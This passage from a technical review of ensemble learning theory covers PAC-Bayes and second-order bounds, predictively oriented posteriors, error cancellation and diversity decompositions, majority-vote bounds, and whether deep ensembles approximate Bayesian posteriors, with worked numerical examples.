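On the mixture task, variational Bayes predicted the midpoint between the two curves, where there were often no data. PAC^m recovered both curves, even though every network in the class predicts a single peak. Giving variational Bayes a more flexible weighting with two peaks left its divergence at 14.19, so the poor result came from the objective rather than the family of weightings. All three tasks suit PAC^m because in each a mixture of wrong models can come very close to the truth.

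Image completion is a less contrived test. The networks were given the top half of an image and predicted the bottom half, for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and grayscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The model treated pixels as independent, which is false for real images. Increasing m from 1 to 32 did not consistently change the results of variational Bayes, while both Masegosa's objective and PAC^m improved rapidly and PAC^m generally did best. The gains levelled off or reversed at larger m. Morningstar and colleagues suggest the growing remainder ψ_m and noisier gradients as possible reasons. Since the training objective leaves out ψ_m, any effect it had would have appeared only as overfitting.

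The benefit was smaller in classification, where a model that outputs ten class probabilities can in principle express any distribution over the ten classes. When the randomness was in the network's weights, all three objectives reached about the same accuracy, but PAC^m and Masegosa's objective did so with a smaller KL divergence from the prior. The advantage was clearer when the randomness was in the activations of one hidden layer, though the accuracies of PAC^m and Masegosa's objective were often hard to tell apart.

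Related work on "direct loss minimization" also finds that the gain depends on the model. *Direct loss minimization algorithms for sparse Gaussian processes* (2020) reports potential for significant improvements over variational Bayes for Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution directly on functions. *On the Performance of Direct Loss Minimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wei, 2022) finds that this pattern does not carry over to neural networks with random weights.

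### Repulsion between the members' losses

Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2021), in *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality*, kept a second-order correction but changed what it measures. Masegosa's diversity term is the variance of the members' probabilities, and theirs is a weighted variance of the members' losses. Let μ again be the average of the members' probabilities for what happened. Let g be their geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average log-probability, and let p_max be the highest probability that any model in the class gives to that outcome. Expanding around g instead of μ leads to

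−ln μ ≤ E_ρ[−ln p] − E_ρ[ p g (ln p − ln g)² / (4 p_max²) ].

The new term doesn't necessarily capture more of the Jensen gap. For the earlier pair of members, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true label, it subtracts 0.010 when p_max = 1, half as much as Masegosa's simple term. The new term is attractive because it is linked to an existing family of training methods.

For an ensemble with equal weights, Futami and colleagues derive another lower limit on the gap from the squared differences between every pair of members' log-losses. Minimising the resulting bound fits each member to the data while pushing the members' losses apart. Particle variational inference methods already did something similar. They train several networks at once and add a repulsion term to each update that pushes the network away from the others, so that the group spreads over the Bayesian posterior.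 Earlier convergence theory for these methods assumed infinitely many networks. Futami and colleagues recovered the repulsion terms of two of these methods from their inequality, with distances between losses replacing distances between parameters, but could not do so for the popular Stein variational gradient descent.

On six small regression data sets, 20 networks trained on the loss-based objective had lower average errors than 20 independently trained networks in every case, and roughly matched an existing particle method. Masegosa's ensemble objective did worse than independent training on four of the six. Futami and colleagues suspect that rewarding variance in the predictions spreads the members too far apart for each to fit the data well.

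The order changed on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the only test here with deep networks, where each ensemble had six ResNet-32 networks. Independent training, in effect the plain deep ensemble, reached 93.5% accuracy and a log-loss of 0.215. The loss-based objective reached 92.8% and 0.238, and Masegosa's objective reached 91.9% and 0.270. So training on a bound that credits diversity produced a worse ensemble than training on one that ignores it.

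### Predictively oriented posteriors

PAC^m still makes two approximations. It averages a finite number of draws, and in practice it restricts ρ to a convenient family such as independent normal distributions. The predictively oriented posterior of McLatchie and colleagues makes neither. It is the weighting that minimises

−(1/n) Σ ln E_ρ[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ

over all possible weightings, where λ sets the strength of the prior. With λ = n and the logarithm moved inside the average, the minimiser would be the Bayesian posterior. McLatchie and colleagues also allow other ways of scoring a predicted distribution, provided that the true distribution gets the best expected score.

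Suppose ten flips of the 0.6 coin give six heads. With equal prior weights and λ = n, optimizing this objective puts 0.63 of the weight on the 0.8 model. The averaged prediction is then 0.578, and its expected log-loss is 0.674, compared with 0.740 for the Bayesian average. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the weight is 0.66 and the loss is 0.673, almost the same as for the best mixture, while the loss of the Bayesian average has risen to 0.778.

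If a single model is right, the weighting concentrates on it, though more slowly than the Bayesian posterior does. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and 100 flips give 80 heads. The predictively oriented posterior leaves about 1.8% of the weight on the 0.2 model, while the Bayesian posterior leaves almost none. This raises expected log-loss by only about 0.0004. If the true probability is 0.9, no model in the class is correct, but mixing can't help, and 90 heads in 100 flips again put essentially all the weight on the 0.8 model.

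McLatchie and colleagues proved general versions of these patterns for independent data, with λ growing roughly like √n. When the model class is correct, the expected error of the new predictions exceeds that of the corresponding Bayesian-style posterior by at most a constant times ln(n)/√n, which falls from 0.092 at 10,000 examples to 0.014 at a million. When some mixture predicts better than every single model, the new predictions are strictly better than that posterior's once n is large enough, and they approach the best mixture at the same ln(n)/√n rate. If a mixture reproduces the truth exactly, the predictions converge to the truth. Under further conditions, the weighting then also converges to the best mixture instead of concentrating on one model.

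The proof requires the training scores of all possible mixtures to be close to their expected values at the same time. Bounded scores meet this requirement, but the log-loss has no upper limit and needs extra restrictions. The theorem uses a λ of order √n, which weights the prior much more heavily than the λ = n in the coin calculations, so it does not cover those calculations. Predictions are guaranteed to be calibrated only if they recover the truth exactly. Calibrated here means that a region given 90% probability contains about 90% of new outcomes.

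McLatchie and colleagues used a 21-parameter regression to predict the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. Redshift measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched an object's light. The model does not fit the data's long tail of high redshifts. The Bayesian prediction intervals were overconfident, especially at levels above 90%. The predictively oriented posterior gave intervals that covered the data far better, and its predictions had a lower log-loss.

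### Sampling the new posterior

Unlike the Bayesian posterior, the predictively oriented posterior has no explicit formula, because the weight of each model depends on the prediction of the whole mixture. No simple rule updates the weights when new data arrive, so they must be optimised again. McLatchie and colleagues first approximated this posterior with a set of interacting models that move in small random steps. This procedure needs careful tuning and, in its simple form, fails for models with many parameters.

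In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie and colleagues showed that such a system with m models, called particles, has an explicit long-run distribution. For the log-loss, its density is proportional to

π(θ₁) ⋯ π(θ_m) × Πᵢ ( (1/m) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θⱼ) )^α, with α = mλ/n.

Standard sampling algorithms, including ones that need no gradients, can draw from this density. The approximation adds an error of order 1/m to the predictions. If α is a whole number, a faster algorithm makes α copies of each data point, randomly assigns each copy to a particle with probability proportional to how well that particle predicts the point, and then updates the particles separately.

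The example for this algorithm used crime counts from 85 French regions in the 1830s. With 256 particles, the algorithm drew 4,000 samples in about two minutes, while a general-purpose sampler took about four hours. Sixteen particles were enough to predict left-out regions significantly better than the Bayesian posterior, with similar computing time. The model had only nine parameters, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks with millions.

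### Detecting a wrong model

The two posteriors tend to agree when the model is right, so a clear disagreement between them can reveal that the model is wrong. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*. They measure the distance between the two predictive distributions, repeat the calculation on many data sets simulated from the fitted model, and check whether the observed distance is unusually large.

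Both posteriors come from nearly the same code. Stein variational gradient descent moves a set of models along the gradients of their log-probabilities. To obtain the predictively oriented version, Liu and colleagues multiply each model's gradient on each example by p_θ/p_ρ, the model's probability for the outcome divided by the average probability across the models. If two equally weighted models give the outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the factors are 1.29 and 0.71. Each model therefore learns most from examples it already predicts better than the group, and different models come to specialise in different parts of the data.

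In simulated regressions, the two predictive distributions had similar spreads when the model was correct, but the predictively oriented one was much wider when the model was wrong. The test detected the errors more often on larger data sets and less often when the model had many parameters. Liu and colleagues' proof that the test's false-alarm rate approaches the intended level covers only models that are linear in their parameters. It also excludes normal priors and assumes a rate of convergence that nobody has yet established.

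Some scientific models take too much computation to simulate repeatedly, so Liu and colleagues also tried comparing the posteriors by eye. They used a simulated seismic survey that reconstructs underground wave speeds from 256 travel times between 16 sensors. The two reconstructions were almost identical when the sensor positions were correct, but differed clearly when the positions were wrong, with the Bayesian one overconfident near the sensors. The comparison took about twice the computation of the Bayesian analysis alone.

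The two posteriors can agree even when the model is wrong. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, both settle on the 0.8 model, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The comparison can detect only errors that mixing would reduce.

### Why not fit a mixture model?

All these methods predict with a mixture, so one could instead define a mixture model and apply ordinary Bayesian statistics to it. This works well if the missing structure is known. When Morningstar and colleagues gave the network two output components on the two-curve task, standard variational Bayes reached a divergence of 0.017, far below the 0.15 that PAC^m reached with the wrong model. PAC^m reached 0.007 with the right model, but they did not check whether its advantage over variational Bayes was more than noise.

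Often the structure is unknown. A mixture model also needs a full set of parameters for each component, which is a lot for a neural network, and a Bayesian treatment needs priors for the number of components and their weights. McLatchie and colleagues add that the parameters of a mixture model are hard to interpret, because its components can swap labels without changing any prediction. They illustrate the alternative, a predictively oriented posterior, with 5,988 putts by professional golfers and a model in which one parameter gives the effect of distance on the log-odds of success. The Bayesian posterior concentrated around a single value of this parameter, while the predictively oriented posterior had two peaks. The two peaks suggest two groups of golfers and express the difference between them in terms of the original model.

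The mathematical difference is still small. For the log-loss, the m-particle density is a Bayesian posterior for a mixture of m equally weighted components, with the likelihood raised to the power α. Without the KL penalty, the objective becomes nonparametric maximum likelihood, an established way of fitting mixtures. Morningstar and colleagues warn that this can overfit severely when the model class is rich. The prior and the penalty therefore provide much of the protection against overfitting that a limit on the number of components would provide in a conventional mixture model.

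A set of networks trained jointly on the log-loss of their average is a mixture model with equal weights. A plain deep ensemble has the same form but trains each component separately. Morningstar and colleagues argue that separate training can't correct a wrong model in the way PAC^m can, because each member minimises only its own loss, but they did not include a plain deep ensemble in their experiments.

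## The view that diversity lets errors cancel

Averaging can also help when the model class contains the truth. Members trained on limited data usually make errors, which vary in size and direction. Where one member predicts too high, another may predict too low, so their average tends to be closer to the truth than a typical member's prediction. A majority vote is correct on an example if most members are, even when some are wrong. This explanation requires only that members fail on different examples.

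Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, call this the cancellation of errors effect. They credit it to a 1985 paper by Eckhardt and Lee on multiversion software, which runs several programs written for the same job. The risk for such a system, as for an ensemble, is that its members may fail on the same inputs.

### The identity for squared error

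Krogh and Vedelsby gave this view an exact form in 1994 for members that predict numbers. Take one example with label y. Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' predictions and f̄ their plain average. A member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's own error, fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y). Squaring gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranged, the result is

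(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

For squared error, an ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus the variance of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. The Jensen gap therefore equals this variance exactly, without the slack in the log-loss version.

Suppose two forecasts of 18 and 23 degrees precede a day of 20 degrees. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average to 6.5. The ambiguity is 6.25, so the averaged forecast of 20.5 has a squared error of 0.25. If the forecasts are 22 and 27 instead, the ambiguity is still 6.25, but the members' average loss is 26.5 and the ensemble's is 20.25, well above the better member's 4. The ambiguity does not depend on the label, so the identity subtracts the same amount for a given disagreement whether the members fall on opposite sides of the truth or on the same side.

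How much averaging helps over many examples depends on how closely the members' errors go together. Suppose each member's error averages zero over repeated training and has variance v, and any two members' errors have correlation r. The expected squared error of the average is then

v/M + (1 − 1/M) r v.

Five members with uncorrelated errors cut the error to 0.2v. With a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to 0.6v, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.5v. In 1996, Ueda and Nakano proved a general version of this formula with a bias term for the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. Averaging a plain deep ensemble therefore doesn't remove errors that the shared training set causes in every member alike.

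Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite the Krogh–Vedelsby identity to explain why all ensembles work. The identity holds only for squared error when the predictions are combined by a plain average.

### Three bounds for majority votes

A different argument applies to votes. For a given example, let w be the share of the voting weight held by members that get it wrong. The vote can be wrong only if w ≥ 1/2. With more than two classes, it may still be right when w ≥ 1/2, because the wrong members can split their votes among several classes. The vote's error rate is therefore at most the probability that w ≥ 1/2 on a new example. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 1/2 is hard to optimise, so three standard bounds replace it with a smooth curve that never falls below it.

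The simplest curve is the straight line 2w, which is at least 1 from one half upwards. Averaged over new examples, w becomes the members' average error rate, e = E_ρ[L(θ)]. This gives the factor-two bound:

error of the vote ≤ 2e.

The factor of two cannot be reduced without further information. Suppose just over half of the members are wrong on 60% of the examples and none are wrong on the rest. If the members take turns being in the wrong half, each is wrong about 30% of the time, but the vote is wrong 60% of the time. The bound is first-order, so it cannot distinguish this ensemble from one whose members' mistakes never coincide.

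The curve 4w² also reaches 1 at one half, and it lies below the line for every smaller w. The square has a useful meaning. If we draw two members independently using the voting weights, w² is the probability that both are wrong on this example. Its average over new examples is the tandem loss, t, and the bound of Masegosa and colleagues follows:

error of the vote ≤ 4t.

The C-bound, which Lacasse and colleagues had found earlier, fits the curve to the ensemble. For any a ≥ 0, the curve ((w − e + a)/(½ − e + a))² is also at least 1 from one half upwards, provided that e < ½. Its average over new examples is (v + a²)/(½ − e + a)², where v = t − e² is now the variance of w from one example to another. Choosing a = e gives back 4t. The choice that makes the average smallest is a = v/(½ − e), which gives

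error of the vote ≤ v/(v + (½ − e)²) = (t − e²)/(t − e + ¼).

The C-bound is therefore never looser than the tandem-loss bound. It is low when the share of wrong members varies little between examples and stays well below one half.

With two classes, the tandem-loss bound can also be written in terms of d, the probability that two drawn members disagree. Two members disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so a drawn member is wrong together with its partner with probability t and wrong alone with probability d/2. Its total error probability is therefore e = t + d/2, and the bound becomes 4e − 2d. Estimating d requires no labels, so unlabelled data can help. However, Masegosa and colleagues point out that estimates of a large quantity such as d converge more slowly than estimates of a small one such as t. As a rule of thumb, they expect this version to do better only when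 the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones, which means more than a million unlabelled examples for 1,000 labelled ones.

### Voters who are wrong 30% of the time

Suppose every member of a two-class ensemble has equal weight and is wrong on 30% of examples, independently of the others. Two different members are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two random draws pick the same member with probability 1/M, in which case both are wrong with probability 0.3. The tandem loss is therefore 0.09 + 0.21/M.

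With three voters, the vote is wrong if exactly two or all three are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.027 = 0.216. The tandem loss is 0.16, so the tandem-loss bound is 0.64 and the C-bound is 0.07/0.11 ≈ 0.636.

| Voters | True error of the vote | Factor-two bound | Tandem-loss bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.636 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.60 | 0.436 | 0.323 |
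| 101 | about 0.00001 | 0.60 | 0.368 | 0.049 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |

For three voters, both second-order bounds are worse than the first-order factor-two bound, even though the voters' errors are independent. The tandem-loss bound is tighter than the factor-two bound only if the tandem loss t is below half the error rate e. With two classes, this means that two drawn members disagree more often than a single member errs. The error rate here is 0.30, and the disagreement rate is 0.28 with three voters and 0.315 with four, so the tandem-loss bound is tighter than the factor-two bound only from the fourth voter on.

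Second-order bounds are thus useful for ensembles with many fairly accurate members whose mistakes overlap little. If the members are wrong only 10% of the time, the factor-two bound stays at 0.20 and the tandem-loss bound falls towards 0.04. If all the members are copies of one model with a 30% error rate, the vote is also wrong 30% of the time, and the three bounds give 0.60, 1.20 and 0.84. The tandem-loss bound is then twice the factor-two bound and gives no information, because it is above 1. It can never be more than twice the factor-two bound, since two members cannot be wrong together more often than one of them is wrong.

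The C-bound is impractical to estimate from data and to optimise, even though it looks like the best choice in the table. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) attributes this to the presence of both t and e in the denominator. With unlimited voters, the denominator is only 0.04. If sampling noise raises the estimate of t from 0.09 to 0.10, the C-bound rises from 0 to 0.20, whereas the tandem-loss bound rises from 0.36 to 0.40.

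### Choosing the voting weights

Masegosa and colleagues turned the tandem-loss bound into a PAC-Bayes bound by applying the ordinary theorem to pairs of members, as in Masegosa's bound for the log-loss. They tested the result on random forests of 100 trees, using data sets of roughly 3,000 to 70,000 examples. They grew each tree until every leaf contained a single class, which makes its performance on its own training examples a poor guide to its true error. They therefore scored each tree on the examples that its random resample had left out, roughly a third of the data. For a pair of trees, they could use only the examples that both had left out, roughly a ninth of the data.

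That shortage of data offsets much of the theoretical advantage. With equal weights, the tandem-loss bound was the tightest on only five data sets, and the factor-two bound was tightest in most cases. Using the bounds to choose the weights reversed the order. Minimising the factor-two bound put all the weight on a few top trees and made the forest considerably worse on the test data of every data set. Minimising the tandem-loss bound spread the weight over many trees, did not have this effect, and sometimes lowered the error. Minimising a first-order bound therefore causes the same problem for votes as for averaged probabilities.

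*On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) describes these three bounds and another that can use groups larger than pairs. In this bound, the vote's error is at most twice the probability that at least half of N members, drawn according to the voting weights, are wrong on a random example. With unlimited independent voters that are each wrong 30% of the time, the bound is 0.60 for N = 1, 0.156 for N = 11, and close to 0 for large N. But the PAC-Bayes penalty grows in proportion to N, so larger groups require more data.

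All four bounds limit a stand-in for the vote's error. In 2021, Zantedeschi and colleagues avoided the stand-in by drawing the set of voting weights at random from a learned distribution. For two classes, the expected error of the resulting vote has an exact formula, so a PAC-Bayes bound can limit that error directly. Bastian and colleagues extended the guarantee to a single set of weights, drawn once and then kept, and report substantially better guarantees than the stand-in bounds give. Their guarantee has no separate term for diversity, so it can certify that an ensemble is good without measuring how much disagreement among its members contributed.

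### One formula for three losses

Ortega and colleagues fitted the results for squared error, log-loss and majority votes into one inequality:

L(ρ) ≤ α ( E_ρ[L(θ)] − 𝔻(ρ) ).

L(ρ) is the ensemble's expected loss and 𝔻(ρ) is its diversity. For each loss, the diversity is the variance of some quantity f across members, averaged over new examples.

| Loss | α | Quantity f whose variance measures diversity | Relation |
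|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, averaged predictions | 1 | The member's prediction | Exact equality |
| Log-loss, averaged probabilities | 1 | The probability the member gave to what happened, divided by √2 times the highest that any model in the class gives | Upper limit |
| 0/1 loss, majority vote | 4 | 1 if the member is wrong, 0 if it is right | Upper limit |

The squared-error row is the Krogh–Vedelsby identity, and the log-loss row is Masegosa's simple second-order bound. The 0/1 row restates the tandem-loss bound. If members holding a share w of the weight are wrong on an example, the variance of f is w − w², so subtracting the diversity from the average error leaves the average of w², which is the tandem loss. Ortega and colleagues also give a PAC-Bayes version of the whole formula, which was new for squared error and votes.

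The same theory splits diversity into two parts:

𝔻(ρ) = (variance of f across both members and examples) − (average covariance between two drawn members).

Covariance measures how much two members' values of f vary together across examples. For the 30% voters, f is 1 on 30% of cases, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Different voters have zero covariance, while a voter's covariance with itself is 0.21. Two voters drawn at random are the same voter with probability 1/M, so the average covariance is 0.21/M. The diversity is then 0.21(1 − 1/M), or 0.14 for three voters. Subtracting it from the error rate of 0.30 gives 0.16, the tandem loss found above.

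Ortega and colleagues suggest that the variance part could explain why random forests are so diverse, since randomising the trees increases it directly. However, diversity is the variance part minus the covariance part, so variance alone does not measure disagreement. Members with identical predictions can have a large variance across examples, but their covariance is equally large and their diversity is zero. Similarly, adding the same function of the input to every regression member can raise the variance by any amount, but it raises the covariance equally and leaves diversity unchanged.

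The formula also gives a condition for an ensemble to beat a particular single model θ*:

E_ρ[L(θ)] − L(θ*)/α < 𝔻(ρ).

For squared error, the ensemble has a lower loss than its better member exactly when the average loss of the members exceeds the better member's loss by less than the diversity. The forecasts of 18 and 23 degrees have an average loss of 6.5, and the better one has a loss of 4. The difference of 2.5 is less than the diversity of 6.25, so the ensemble is better than either forecast. For the forecasts of 22 and 27 degrees, the diversity is also 6.25 but the difference is 22.5, so the ensemble is worse than the better forecast.

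For majority votes, the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. If each voter has a 30% error rate, the theorem guarantees that the ensemble beats a single voter only when the diversity exceeds 0.30 − 0.075 = 0.225. The diversity of independent voters with this error rate never exceeds 0.21, so the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement even for a million of them, although their majority vote is almost never wrong. In general, the theorem can prove that voting helps independent voters only if their error rate is below 25%.

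The factor of 4 causes this weakness. In Ortega and colleagues' experiments, the 0/1 bound was quite loose, and they suggest that bounds with a factor α closer to 1 may exist. Such bounds would need extra assumptions about the ensemble, because no constant smaller than 4 holds for every ensemble. In the case where just over half of the members are wrong on 60% of the examples, the tandem loss is about 0.15 and the vote's error is 0.60, about four times as much.

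### Why more diversity isn't always better

Increasing diversity lowers the error only if the members' average loss stays the same, although Ortega and colleagues' inequality seems to imply that it always does. Wood and colleagues made this condition precise by adding diversity to the classical split of a model's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the loss that even the best possible prediction would have. Bias and variance are defined by training a model many times, with a new training set or a new random start each time, and finding the centre of its predictions. Bias is the loss of that centre measured against the best possible prediction, and variance is how far the predictions from individual training runs scatter around the centre.

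For an ensemble, Wood and colleagues proved that

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity is how far the members of one ensemble scatter around their combined prediction, averaged over training runs. Bias and variance here are averages over the individual members. Unlike the bounds above, this is an equality, and it holds for a wide family of losses that includes squared error and the log-loss.

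The equality requires the members to be combined with what Wood and colleagues call the centroid combiner. It returns the prediction that, when treated as the truth, gives the members the lowest average loss. For squared error, this is the ordinary average. For the log-loss, it is a normalised geometric mean. The combiner multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the M-th root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For neural networks, this amounts to averaging the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities.

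Plain deep ensembles average their members' probabilities instead of taking the normalized geometric mean. Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-class problem. Averaging gives 0.70, and the geometric mean gives 0.75. The geometric mean's log-loss is 0.112 lower than the members' average log-loss, whichever class is true. With averaged probabilities, the reduction is 0.043 if A is true, so that the confident member is right, and 0.294 if B is true, so that it is wrong. Because the reduction from averaging probabilities depends on the label, Wood and colleagues call it "dependency" and do not count it as diversity. They do not claim that the geometric mean predicts better.

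This theory and the account based on wrong models also differ over the choice of combiner. In the two-curve regression task of Morningstar and colleagues, averaging the networks' probabilities recovered both curves. The normalised geometric mean of two single-peaked predictions, one on each curve, is a single peak halfway between them, where there are often no data. A combiner that makes the split exact can therefore remove the benefit of mixing wrong models.

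If all the members share one architecture and one training procedure, they have the same centre. With the centroid combiner, the ensemble's bias then equals that of its members, and diversity can't exceed their average variance, so the most the ensemble can do is remove all the variance. Wood and colleagues saw this when predicting California house prices. Thirty bagged decision trees of unlimited depth had a mean squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was the average bias, so more trees could have reduced the error very little. Members from different model families can have different centres, and in that case the ensemble's bias is lower than the average bias of its members.

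An ensemble can become more diverse and still get worse. If five members have independent errors, no bias and variance v under squared error, their diversity is 0.8v, and the ensemble's error above the noise is the remaining 0.2v. Doubling v for every member doubles the diversity, but it also doubles the ensemble's error, because average variance rises by more than diversity does. More diversity is certain to lower the error only when bias and variance stay fixed.

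When Wood and colleagues bagged regression trees of a given depth, the trees' average bias and variance stayed constant as the ensemble grew, and all the improvement came from diversity. Changing the members themselves changes bias and variance as well as diversity. Wood and colleagues also compared ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units to ensembles of networks with 100 on the MNIST handwritten digits. The small networks were much more diverse, but the large ones had lower bias and variance, and their ensemble made better predictions.

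This accounting can also describe a wrong model class. Suppose that each training run on the biased coin is equally likely to end at the 0.8 model or the 0.2 model. The centre of these predictions is 0.5. A member's expected log-loss is 0.916, made up of 0.673 noise, 0.020 bias and 0.223 variance, and a large ensemble removes all of the variance. Masegosa would attribute this gain to mixing wrong models, while in Wood and colleagues' theory it is cancelled variance. Because the gain is the same size under both descriptions, telling them apart takes experiments that change the model class or the amount of data.

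### What happens under 0/1 loss

No split of this kind exists for the error rate of a majority vote. Wood and colleagues instead measure effects, following James and Hastie. The diversity-effect is the members' average error rate minus the vote's error rate. Defined this way, the effects satisfy an additive formula for any loss, because the terms cancel by construction. The diversity-effect is therefore a label for the benefit of voting, not a prediction of it from how much the members disagree. It can be negative. In the earlier example of three members and six examples, each member was wrong on two examples and the vote on three, so the diversity-effect is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

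Wood and colleagues prove that no definition can avoid this. Under 0/1 loss, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error always depends on the labels, whatever rule combines the predictions. For two classes, a formula by Brown and Kuncheva shows how:

average member error − vote error = (disagreement with the vote where the vote is right) − (disagreement with the vote where it is wrong).

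They called these two quantities good and bad diversity. A member that disagrees with a correct vote has made a mistake that the others outvoted, whereas one that disagrees with a wrong vote was right but was outvoted. Three independent voters that are each wrong 30% of the time have a good diversity of 0.147 and a bad diversity of 0.063. The difference, 0.084, is how much voting lowers the error, from 0.300 to 0.216. The six-example case has no good diversity.

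In *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, Bian and Chen (2019) derived a similar split for weighted votes with two classes, where the diversity term also depends on the labels. They combined this with earlier theory about how decisively a classifier gets its training examples right, and concluded that more diversity lowers the error on new data only within certain ranges. They also describe a long dispute over whether measures of diversity help in building classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker had found only weak links between these measures and ensemble error, but other researchers' experiments showed the opposite.

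Wood and colleagues' results suggest how both findings could be right. They measured diversity with the log-loss formula and compared it with how much the ensemble's error rate improved on that of its members. When they changed only the number of bagged networks, the squared correlation between the two was 0.998 for small networks and 0.992 for large ones. When they kept ten bagged trees and varied their depth, it fell to about 0.59, because the trees' bias and variance were changing too. The same diversity measure can therefore predict success well in a study that varies the number of members and poorly in one that varies the members themselves.

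## The view that diverse members are samples from a Bayesian posterior

An ensemble gains from disagreement among its members because their errors cancel, but this does not explain why networks that all fit the training data well disagree. On the Bayesian account, they disagree because there is too little data to determine which network is right. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) gives the fullest statement of this view.

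Two networks might fit a set of training photographs equally well but give a new photograph "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15. Using only one would mean reporting a confidence that the data do not support, whereas the average, 0.55, reflects the uncertainty between them. Wilson and Izmailov attribute the overconfidence of single networks to ignoring this uncertainty, and they expect averaging to help most when a model has far more parameters than the data can determine, as modern networks do.

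Nobody can compute the Bayesian model average exactly for a large network. Wilson and Izmailov point out that users need only the averaged prediction, so a few well-chosen networks may be enough. A second member whose predictions match the first adds almost nothing to the average, however probable it is under the posterior. Predictions tend to vary little within a basin, the region of starting points from which training leads to the same solution, and much more between basins. This favours plain deep ensembles over the usual Bayesian approximations, which spread their samples around one trained solution.

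One experiment tested this view on a small regression problem, where 200 separate chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but nearly exact sampler, could supply the true Bayesian average. An ensemble of 50 independently trained networks came close to that average, including in the gaps between clusters of data, and adding networks brought it closer. Standard variational inference, which stays in one basin, was far too confident in the gaps, and drawing more samples did not help.

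Wilson and Izmailov also proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a normal distribution around each independently trained solution and samples 20 networks from each. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, it had a lower log-loss than a plain deep ensemble with the same number of training runs, especially under heavy blur. This fits the idea that covering more of the posterior helps. However, a variant with only one network per run, made by averaging the weights from late in that run, also beat the plain ensemble, so better individual members may explain part of the gain.

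### What separate training runs find

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) measures how much separately trained networks differ. It compares their weights and also counts how often two networks predict different labels, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from different random starts had nearly orthogonal weights, and their predictions differed much more than those of snapshots from a single run.

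They also sampled networks around one trained solution in four ways, including randomly switching off units and fitting normal distributions to recent weights. Some of these samples lay far from the original in weight space but still made similar predictions. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, and measured how far five networks' predictions diverged from their average. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, about 0.15 for snapshots of one run or steps in random directions from its solution, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two kinds of normal distribution.

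Networks from independent training runs are still less diverse than they could be. If two networks each label 90% of images correctly in a ten-class problem and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18.9% of images. Fort and colleagues derived this limit and found that real networks disagreed less often. Random initialization and the order of the training data both contributed to the diversity, but initialization contributed more.

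These measurements support the claim that separate runs find different plausible networks. They don't single out the Bayesian explanation, because error cancellation also requires members to disagree in this way. The Bayesian account further requires the members to represent the posterior, which depends partly on the proportions in which different networks appear.

### Do plain ensembles sample the posterior?

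*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) derives the distribution that an idealised plain ensemble samples from. Under continuous gradient descent and some technical conditions, the probability that a member ends at a given minimum of the training loss is the share of random starts in that minimum's basin. The posterior instead weights each region of parameter space by its prior probability and by how well the parameters there explain the data.

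The distribution of ensemble members can differ greatly from the posterior. If two minima have equally large basins, a plain ensemble splits its members evenly between them. But with many examples, the posterior strongly favours the one with the lower training loss, provided that the two are equally wide and have equal prior weight nearby. Conversely, linear regression with more examples than parameters usually has a single minimum, so every run ends at the same line and the ensemble has no diversity, even if the posterior is wide. Wild and colleagues conclude that plain ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

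### What repulsion adds

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, changed the training rule so that the members do approach the posterior. They train all members together and move each one in the direction

∇ ln p(θᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(θᵢ, θⱼ) / Σⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ and k is a similarity score that is highest when two members coincide. The first term pulls a member towards more probable parameter settings. On its own, it gives ordinary separate training with a prior, and each member stops at a peak of the posterior. The second term pushes a member away from its neighbours. Its sum estimates how steeply the logarithm of the members' density changes at that point.

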